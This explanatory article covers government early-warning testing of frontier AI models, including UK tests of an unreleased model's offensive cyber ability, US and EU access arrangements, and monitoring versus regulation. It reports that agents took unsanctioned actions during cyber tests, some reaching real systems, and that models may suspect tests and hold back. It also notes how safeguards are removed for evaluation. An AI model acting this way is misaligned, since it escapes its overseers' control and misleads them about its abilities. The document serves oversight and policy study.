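# Government early warning of rapid AI progress: testing models inside government before release

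## What a government early-warning system for AI is

In a government early-warning system for AI, officials test the most capable models themselves, ideally before public release, and pass what they learn to people who can prepare. Britain's system produced such a warning in late 2026. From 10 to 13 November, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British science department, tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that the American company OpenAI had not yet released. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model reached its target in a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute gave the findings to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, before he spoke about AI on 30 November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin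 en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A day later, the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British network defenders, issued a public warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest of its time, and its developer is the company that trains it. The frontier moves with each release, so evaluators have to guess which upcoming model will belong to it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used the computing power used in training as a rough guide, but acknowledges in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that this could miss other systems that pose a risk.

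A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. This can differ from what the model does in ordinary use, because safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) limit what users can get from it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its safeguards hold back more of that skill. Governments therefore want to test models with safeguards off, since a clever user may get around them and a thief who steals the model may remove them.

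Pre-deployment testing takes place before a model reaches customers or the public, but often after the developer's own staff have started using it. This internal deployment has its own checks. OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation, done before internal use, that tests whether the model behaves as its makers intend. A government that tests a model in the last week before launch may be testing one that has already written code inside the company for some time.

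An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot take it back, and people who download it can train away its safeguards, so the only thing left to work on after release is defence.

### From signal to decision

Six links connect the first hint of a new ability to a government's response.

1. Signal: news of a coming model or of a jump in ability enters, and a choice of what to test, and how soon, leaves.
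2. Access: a request to the developer enters, and a model in testable form, with or without its safeguards, leaves.
3. Test: the model and a set of tasks enter, and scores and records of its behaviour leave.
4. Inference: the scores enter, along with earlier results and an account of how the ability could lead to harm, and a judgement about the world outside the test leaves.
5. Warning: the judgement enters, and a message to someone able to act on it leaves.
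6. Decision: the message enters, in competition with costs and other priorities, and an action leaves, or a deliberate choice to do nothing.

Signals had appeared months before the November case. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier UK AISI exercise called The Last Ones. In August OpenAI announced that, based on its own preliminary tests, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

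In November, UK AISI got access to a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards. It tested the model on a cyber range, a mock network for practising attacks. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing this range, called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find. The model started on a machine with a network connection but no login, and had to recover a stored, scrambled form of the password for the administrator account in the simulated company's research systems. It received that objective but no hints. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

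It is much less clear what this result means for a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats. No security staff watched the network or responded to the intrusion, a standard Windows protection for stored credentials was off, and the software lacked the most recent patches. A misconfigured router also gave the models unintended access to internal servers from the start. These conditions made the range easier to attack, but the models may have done better with a larger budget, better software around them or a human to steer them. The test is stronger evidence of differences between models than of the risk to companies, because GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same range and made no progress. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, did not accept the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened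 organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British ones unaided.

Diario TI reports that Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, to patch exposed systems within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect exposed old systems that nobody can patch or monitor. This public warning came about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so it gave no lead time (the interval between a usable warning and the moment a capability becomes widely available) for the version with safeguards. It did give some lead time for the capability without safeguards, which Haigh expects to appear in open-weight models during 2027.

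The Prime Minister received a second warning in the same few days, this time about AI improving itself. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to him on 29 November, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes from the letter. Developers increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the institute told him that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It was "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. A minister has reason to weigh this warning differently from the cyber warning, because it is a judgement about where a whole industry is heading, while the cyber warning rests on a dozen runs that the institute can repeat on a corrected range. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary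 committee on 30 November. He also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records.

### Why governments start behind

Developers are the first to see what a new model can do. By August OpenAI had enough test results to suspect that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, but the public learned this only when the company chose to announce it. Developers also decide who else gets access. UK AISI gets early access through voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, no organisation outside the United States had access to it. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in October that he was confident of testing the latest models, but added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology"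 has to be realistic about how permanent any such access is.

Developers also have a financial interest in the results of their own tests. A company earns revenue once its model is on sale, and it also designs the internal tests, reads the scores and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists checking company claims first among the benefits of outside testing, and argues that independent evaluators have no conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to look for. The commercial incentive can lead a company to overstate a model's abilities as well as understate them, because a high score on a hard task is good advertising. This doesn't imply that developers lie. After Zero Energy, AISI said that its results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. But a minister is better placed with that confirmation from the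 government's own testers than with only the company's word.

State testers can use intelligence about hostile groups and their methods, much of it too sensitive to share with a company. This is the main argument for doing some of the testing inside government rather than leaving it all to private auditors. Even so, each test shows officials only how one model performs at one time. In its early lessons, UK AISI judged the science too immature for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

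### How quickly the picture changes

Officials have less time to catch up when AI progresses quickly. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports a comparison by UK AISI for 2026. Before April, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, finished the considerably harder Zero Energy in all 11 runs that went to completion. UK AISI had expected no public model to do this in 2026, and cyber progress outpaced its forecasts even though the institute kept raising them during the year.

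The two ranges differ too much in design to give a rate of progress. Forecasters express that rate as a doubling time, the time a measured quantity takes to double. Time and cost on the same range are easier to compare. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve Zero Energy, and its November successor needed less than half the time and money.

Abilities also spread from closed models to open-weight ones within months. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Legislation takes much longer. The European Union's AI Act, for example, took more than three years to go from proposal to law, from April 2021 to August 2024.

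### The institutions

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed in 2021 that governments measure AI progress themselves, but the first institutes date from 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced Britain's AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Within about a year it had run several pre-deployment tests and begun to organise joint testing with its American counterpart. The institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, does not approve or ban models.

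In November 2023 the United States also announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also give it versions with weaker safeguards, and the new agreements allow tests in classified settings. Its name may have changed again, as Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) refers to it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence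 service, has more recently gained a role in the work, and Executive Order 14409 now sets terms for early access to models with strong cyber abilities.

The European Commission created the EU AI Office in early 2024 to oversee the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It began as part of a regulator, unlike the British and American institutes, which began as research and standards bodies. Japan and Singapore also set up institutes in 2024, South Korea and Canada followed that November, and India announced one in January 2025. By then, nine countries and the European Union had founded an international network to share testing methods. Most of these newer bodies have no domestic frontier developer to ask for a model. On 30 November 2026, Burnham offered other countries the expertise of UK AISI, which by its own count employs more than 100 technical staff.

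## How watching capabilities differs from regulating specific harms

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, published two years before the first of these institutes opened, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that AI kept surprising governments because officials had no regular way to find out what it could do. Officials mostly learned about AI from occasional meetings with experts. Meanwhile, private companies such as Clearview AI had spread facial recognition, and deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos) had become easy to make. Researchers had worked on the underlying technologies for more than a decade and had published much of their progress, so a government that followed this work could have started addressing both problems much earlier.

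Monitoring helps officials learn about an ability that may turn out to be useful, harmful or both, whereas a rule about a specific harm sets out what people must or must not do. Most governments want some of each, and much of the disagreement is about which should come first.

### What Whittlestone and Clark proposed

Whittlestone was then a researcher at Cambridge, and Clark was at Anthropic, one of the developers whose models governments now test. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. Their example is the inflation rate, which governments track continuously because they need it to manage the economy.

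Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure both AI systems already in use and new capabilities. Their main example of a system in use is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others performed differently across genders and skin types. A year later NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark proposed running such tests continuously, since companies keep updating their products. For new capabilities, governments would count publications, follow scores on standard tests, and track the computing power, data and money that go into research. They would look more closely at fields that matter for security. For instance, a jump in research on AI for attacking computer systems might lead a government to spend more on cyber defence.

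Government would set the objectives and keep the core datasets and tools, though universities and companies could do part of the work. Whittlestone and Clark expected this to produce results suited to actual decisions, and to give the civil service people who understand the technology. They also worried that nobody in government would listen to the measurement body, so they proposed starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy problem that a particular group of officials already had.

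The paper contains no budget. The cheapest version would give extra money to existing government teams that do similar work, and the most expensive would set up a new department. Later proposals for the United States give figures for parts of the idea. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) recommended raising NIST's funding for AI programmes by $15 million. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI. These figures don't show how much the cost of the same work has risen, because the first is an increase and the second is the whole budget for a body with more tasks.

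Whittlestone and Clark promised fairly modest early warning, saying governments would be "less likely to be caught off guard by new developments". Language models trained with more computing power had tended to have more potential for benefit and harm, so officials who knew where companies were using large amounts of it would have an idea of who was about to build something powerful. The paper doesn't estimate how many months of notice this would give.

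It also leaves out testing before release, which has since become central to the British system. According to a footnote, governments would analyse commercially available products and would not seek privileged access to company information. Companies might share confidential information about emerging security threats, but officials would otherwise see only what ordinary customers see. Under that design, UK AISI could have noticed the general trend in AI hacking, but it could not have tested GPT-6.2 Astra until customers got it. Testing before release gives a more specific warning, but it also makes the government more dependent on the developer's cooperation.

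### What government is better placed to see

By 2023 public information had become a weaker basis for monitoring. That year OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, the computing power used to train it or how the dataset was built, citing competition and safety. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, used this case to explain why government shouldn't leave monitoring to others. Epoch, a non-profit that catalogues large models, depends on what developers publish, so it misses unreleased models. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to maintain, relies on news stories and user reports, and probably contains too many spectacular failures and too few small, common ones.

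Government has an advantage over these groups because companies may tell officials things they would never publish, and a legislature can compel companies that refuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested starting with a voluntary exchange, in which companies would warn government of new capabilities and get regulatory guidance in return. If that failed, the law could require disclosure for systems above some level of risk. It could also require cloud companies to collect documentation from customers who train models on their machines. The institute also wanted government to ask for notice of large training runs, so that it would hear about them before there was any model to test.

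However, sector regulators can judge some AI tools better than a central testing team can. The British medicines regulator, for example, is well placed to judge an AI diagnostic tool because it already knows the makers of diagnostic devices and how hospitals use them. British legal powers also mostly apply only within the country, while companies develop many frontier capabilities abroad. The institute did not settle which statutory powers monitoring would need.

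US experience suggests that even a light requirement needs a secure legal basis. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that this would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. Some conservatives objected to the administration's use of the Defense Production Act as the legal basis for the rule, and the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

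### The comparison with harm-specific rules

The European Union's AI Act contains two kinds of harm-specific rule that make useful comparisons. One is a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, which has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The legal text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

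The other kind consists of duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps run critical infrastructure or decides who gets into a school. Providers of these systems must use training data that meets quality criteria, keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the legal requirements. These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports.

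| | Capability monitoring | Ban on intimate imagery | High-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials observe | What a model can do, and the trend from one model to the next | What a system is meant or likely to produce, its safeguards, and how people use it | How a provider builds, documents and checks a system for a particular use |
| When it acts | Before release if officials have access, otherwise afterwards | When someone puts the system on the market or uses it | Before the system goes on the market, and during use |
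| Whom it binds | Nobody, unless a law requires disclosure or testing | Providers and users of the system | Mainly providers, with some duties for organisations that use the system |
| What it produces | Knowledge: scores, forecasts and warnings | A prohibition, with fines | Duties, with evidence of compliance |
| Legal power needed | None for public data; consent or a statute for company secrets and unreleased models | A statute and authorities to enforce it | A statute, authorities, technical standards and assessment bodies |

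In practice, the approaches overlap most in what officials observe. The imagery ban covers apps made to undress people, as well as any general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards and whose capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. To apply the ban to a general generator, an authority has to find out what the generator can do and how easily users get past its filters. This is much the same work as a capability evaluation, except that a bad result can lead to a fine.

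The AI Act also has rules that combine monitoring with duties, requiring providers to produce knowledge about risks as well as reduce them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate the risks, act to reduce them and report serious incidents.

### One example: a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at finding unknown software flaws. This is close to a real case, since Winter and Bullock cite reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of such flaws, many critical.

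A typical hacking law has no effect when a developer finishes training a model, and probably none when the developer releases it. Winter and Bullock think that releasing a similar model to the public without warning would likely have been legal in the United States, even though it might have caused significant harm. An employee worried about the release might then have no violation to report, which is one reason they want legal protection for staff who warn officials of a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. The hacking law applies once a criminal uses the model to find a flaw in a hospital's network and breaks in. By then the hospital has already lost its data, though the police can look for the intruder and the threat of punishment may deter others.

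With monitoring, evaluators get the model before release, give it software to examine, and compare what it finds with the results of earlier models. They tell the national cyber defence agency, which warns software companies and network operators so that they can fix flaws and replace old systems. This can all happen before anyone has misused the model. But the developer can still release it immediately, and operators can ignore the warning. The warning also has to come early enough, which Britain's public warning about the released version of GPT-6.2 Astra did not.

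The EU banned the ability of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which nobody has a legitimate need to do. Defenders, however, need to find security flaws before attackers do. The same list of flaws could help a hospital's security team or a criminal, and a general ban would take the tool away from both. It makes more sense for governments to punish break-ins and monitor AI capabilities so they can warn defenders what is coming.

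### Should information come first?

Winter and Bullock make the fullest recent case for gathering information before writing detailed rules. They want governments to spend heavily on expertise, testing and reporting now, and to hold off on such rules until the need is clear. One reason is that nobody can list the harms of a general-purpose model in advance, since even its developer may not know everything it can do.

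Early rules also go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base version had reportedly cost less than $6 million in its final training run. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but the bill's cut-off would still have become outdated. Caputo finds a similar weakness in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can also improve a model by letting it reason for longer when someone uses it, which a count of training operations may not reflect.

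Monitoring has the same problem to some degree. Whittlestone and Clark's early warning also relied on computing power, which the Ada Lovelace Institute cautioned might become a poorer guide as training grew more efficient. New tests also take time to build. UK AISI, for example, spent five months working on Zero Energy. Still, an institute can replace an outdated test without a legislative vote.

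The remaining argument is that preparation takes years, because a government must hire scarce experts and set up secure ways to test models and share results. If a government waits until the danger is obvious, Winter and Bullock expect it to act clumsily and then find its hasty rules hard to undo. A government that prepares early can still choose strict rules, light ones or none.

Knowledge is of little use to officials who can't act on it, though the usual reply is that other people can. After the Gender Shades study, IBM changed its facial recognition systems to reduce bias, though no law required it, and Whittlestone and Clark hoped that public rankings would put similar pressure on other companies. But NIST still found large disparities across the industry a year later, so publicity probably works only on some companies some of the time. It is likely to work better in cyber defence, where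 the people who receive the warning have their own reasons to act.

Legal power doesn't guarantee results either. On the first day of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank's count in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. One day is too short to judge the ban, but Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed the authorities that are supposed to enforce the AI Act, fifteen months after they were due.

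A more serious worry is that monitoring becomes an excuse for delay, because opponents of a rule can always ask for more evidence. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures still allow stricter rules, and that people who want those rules now should support the measures anyway. They also recommend if-then commitments, which are rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met. These commitments seem to me the better answer, because they set in advance how much evidence is enough.

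 Without such a trigger, officials could go on monitoring indefinitely.

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses for a different reason. It had set them before the means of checking them were ready. According to a recital in Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national assessment systems were late, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Mayer Brown (2026) likewise explains the postponement as a way to get the standards and other support in place.

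Where a harm is already well understood, the case for waiting is weak. Whittlestone and Clark listed deepfakes among governments' known problems in 2021. The EU agreed a ban on sexualised deepfakes only in May 2026, after an international outcry over sexual images made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*. The ban then applied within seven months of the agreement. The digital rights network EDRi, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), calls the new bans rushed and argues that the AI Act already had a proper process for adding them. Earlier attention to a known problem might have avoided both the long wait and the hurry.

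Some critics also fear that attention to future abilities crowds out the harms AI causes today. The original proposals give little support for this fear. Whittlestone and Clark begin with bias and other failures in deployed systems, and the first pilot the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests is a national record of harms. Caputo adds that rules for frontier models often supplement existing rules against discrimination and exploitation, so other regulators can concentrate on those problems. But money and skilled staff are limited, and the British warnings of November 2026 were about hacking and self-improving AI. The critics would have a point about a government that funded only this kind of testing, since it would have adopted only half of the 2021 proposal.

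### The line between monitoring and licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until an authority approves it. Winter and Bullock compare this with the American system for medicines, in which a company has to prove that its product is safe before selling it. If the testers are late or unsure, the release goes ahead under monitoring but has to wait under licensing. Pre-deployment testing is a form of licensing if the developer needs a favourable result to release the model, and a form of monitoring if it doesn't.

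Monitoring could gradually turn into licensing, since an agency that can recognise a dangerous model will be tempted to ask for the power to stop it. Winter and Bullock accept this risk and want elected politicians to supervise the agency closely. They also point out that reporting, evaluations and whistleblower protections give officials no power to block a release. They left wider emergency powers out of their proposals, partly because they believe the US Department of War misused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

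Formal limits on testers' power may not stop early testing from becoming a licence in practice. A developer that wants government contracts or fears stricter laws may hold back a model until the testers are satisfied, even if no law requires it. Executive Order 14409 includes a disclaimer about licensing, yet a dispute arose in 2026 over whether this had happened. A fixed time limit would make testing easier to distinguish from licensing. If the developer may release the model when the testing period ends, whatever the testers have found, the testers can warn the government but can't block the release by taking longer.

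## How governments get access to unreleased models

An unreleased model normally runs only on machines that its developer owns or rents, so officials can test it only if the developer agrees to share it or a law requires it. The form of access also matters, and it can range from a login to a full copy of the model.

### What access can consist of

In the simplest form of access, evaluators send the model questions or tasks over a network connection and get answers back, much as a paying customer does. This shows them what customers will be able to get from the model and how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. They learn less about the model's ability, because if it declines to write an attack program, they can't tell whether it could have written one. The developer can also usually see everything they send, which is a problem when a test question draws on secret intelligence.

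Testing a model without its safeguards helps evaluators tell whether it is unable to do a task or is refusing to. Developers can switch off filters and monitoring for one user because these run alongside the model. Refusal training changes the model itself, so the developer has to supply a different version, such as one trained to comply with every request. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with "reduced or removed" safeguards. Safeguards that are reduced but not removed can still have a large effect on test results. A model that has all the skills for a ten-step task but has a 10% chance of refusing each step will finish only about 35% of its attempts (0.9^10), and an evaluator who doesn't notice the refusals will underrate it.

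These versions are also riskier to handle. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports on 122 cyber test runs with agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) in late July 2026. UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the agents reached real systems outside the test, but the institute found no resulting harm.

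Evaluators may also get access to the model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but customers often see only a summary. With the full text, evaluators can check whether a model misunderstood the task, ran out of time, or suspected a test and held back. Two models may both score zero even though one was a single step from finishing, and that near miss is a useful hint about what the next model could do. But the written steps are an imperfect record, because an answer can depend on things the model never writes down.

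Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on examples that the evaluators choose. They can use it to remove what is left of the refusal training, or to train the model to use unfamiliar tools. They can also use it to check for hidden ability. If a model does badly on a task and then does well after training on a few dozen examples, it probably had most of the skill already, since so few examples can't teach much. Developers can offer fine-tuning through an interface and keep the model on their own machines, though they may then see the evaluators' examples.

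The fullest form of access is a copy of the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. Evaluators who hold the weights can run the model in a closed facility where the developer can't watch. They can study its internal workings while it runs, and repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model. But the weights are the developer's most valuable product, so a government that holds them needs enough security to protect them, as well as enough specialised computers to run them. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warns that sensitive model details gathered in federal systems could attract attackers.

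Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies don't have the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models (reported in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If he is right, it matters more to test models without safeguards and with fine-tuning, since those tests give some idea of what a thief could do with a stolen model.

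Evaluators also need time and computing capacity. UK AISI's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra included twelve runs over four days. At the median pace, those runs would take about 185 hours in total, nearly twice the 96 hours available, so the institute must have run several at once. If the developer had allowed only one run at a time, the institute could have made only about half as many attempts.

### Voluntary agreements

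Most government access so far has depended on the developer's consent. CAISI announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements allowed it to access major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

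CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the agreements as ongoing, with updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda record what each side intends to do and usually can't be enforced in court.

The agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. In return for access, each company gets feedback from people who know about threats it can't see, and can fix problems before customers find them. NIST did not say in its announcement whether the weights move to government machines for the classified tests that the agreements allow.

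CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but that total doesn't show how often it got a model before release or how many days it had to test one. NIST gives the figure right after describing work both before and after release, and adds only that some of the models were still unreleased.

Britain's system also relies on developers' consent. In October 2025 the government told Parliament that UK AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023, some before deployment and others after, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Three months later a member of Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had shared Gemini 3 early, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their newest models. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's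 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This discretion may help keep developers willing to share their models, but it also makes it harder for Parliament to tell when one has stopped cooperating.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 sets out a separate procedure for models with strong cyber abilities. Officials had 60 days to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests whose details stay secret) and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency.

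A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development will count as covered. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in important systems. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such help.

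The government sees a covered model before any other trusted partner does, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* correctly reports. Many press accounts describe the window differently. O'Brien (2026), for example, reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the government can examine models for up to 30 days before their public release. The order affects how much warning officials get. If partners receive a model three weeks before the public, the government could have it for up to 51 days before public release, rather than 30.

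But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could share a model only three days before its partners get it and still fit the wording. A draft of the order that Trump abandoned in May reportedly had a longer window.

The procedure also leaves out a lot. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that is unusually good at biology, or at building better AI, could stay below the threshold. CAISI's agreements, by contrast, cover national-security capabilities in general. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) cites an Axios report that the review applies only to closed models. Early access is arguably more useful for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that people familiar with the plan told Politico it would cover only the top models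 from US developers. The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders can't check either report.

The order makes participation voluntary, and section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. In practice, developers seem to have had less choice. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partner lists in their early-access programmes. The White House continued to call participation voluntary, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary"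 in name only.

The critics' view is compatible with the legal text, because the clause on licensing limits only what officials may do under section 3, and they keep their powers under other laws. Earlier in June, the administration had used one of those powers against two of Anthropic's models, so a developer that receives a request a few weeks later has reason to consider what happens if it declines.

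This pressure does seem to get governments access to unreleased models. Google put Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, through the voluntary process in the autumn, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. But pressure depends on how much an administration cares, and it leaves developers without clear rules on what they have to share. The Congressional Research Service lists other ways the order could fall short: a major developer might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

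### Compulsory powers

The European Commission has a stronger legal right to test models than CAISI or UK AISI. Article 92 of the AI Act allows its AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, for two purposes. The first is to check whether a provider is complying with the Act, if the provider's documents don't settle the question. The second is to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, but must give its reasons and a deadline. Since August 2026 it can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

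The main weakness of this power for early warning is that the Commission can probably insist on testing a model only once the provider has put it on the EU market, when customers already have it. This is because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider can also keep a model out of the EU altogether. The Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk. The notification may come before release, but it is much less informative than a test.

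In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make testing a condition of deployment. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code and weights on request. Developers that deployed a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

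The bill went to a Senate committee after its introduction. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service still treated mandatory federal testing as an open question for Congress. It cited the proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require pre-deployment evaluations of certain models, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that would outline security testing for frontier models.

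Compulsion has drawbacks for the testers too. The developer's engineers have to remove safeguards, set up tools and explain odd results, and a company sharing a model willingly will probably do more of this than one complying with an order and having lawyers check every answer. But a statute can specify the level of access and the number of days, and a company can't quietly drop out. A sensible law would probably set a minimum and leave room for voluntary agreements that go further. Britain may yet legislate. According to eWeek, Narayan defended the voluntary system in August 2026 but declined to rule out a statutory one.

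### Britain loses and regains access

On 16 June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A month later, Oxford researchers warned Parliament that such access depends on commercial relationships that others can change or withdraw, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

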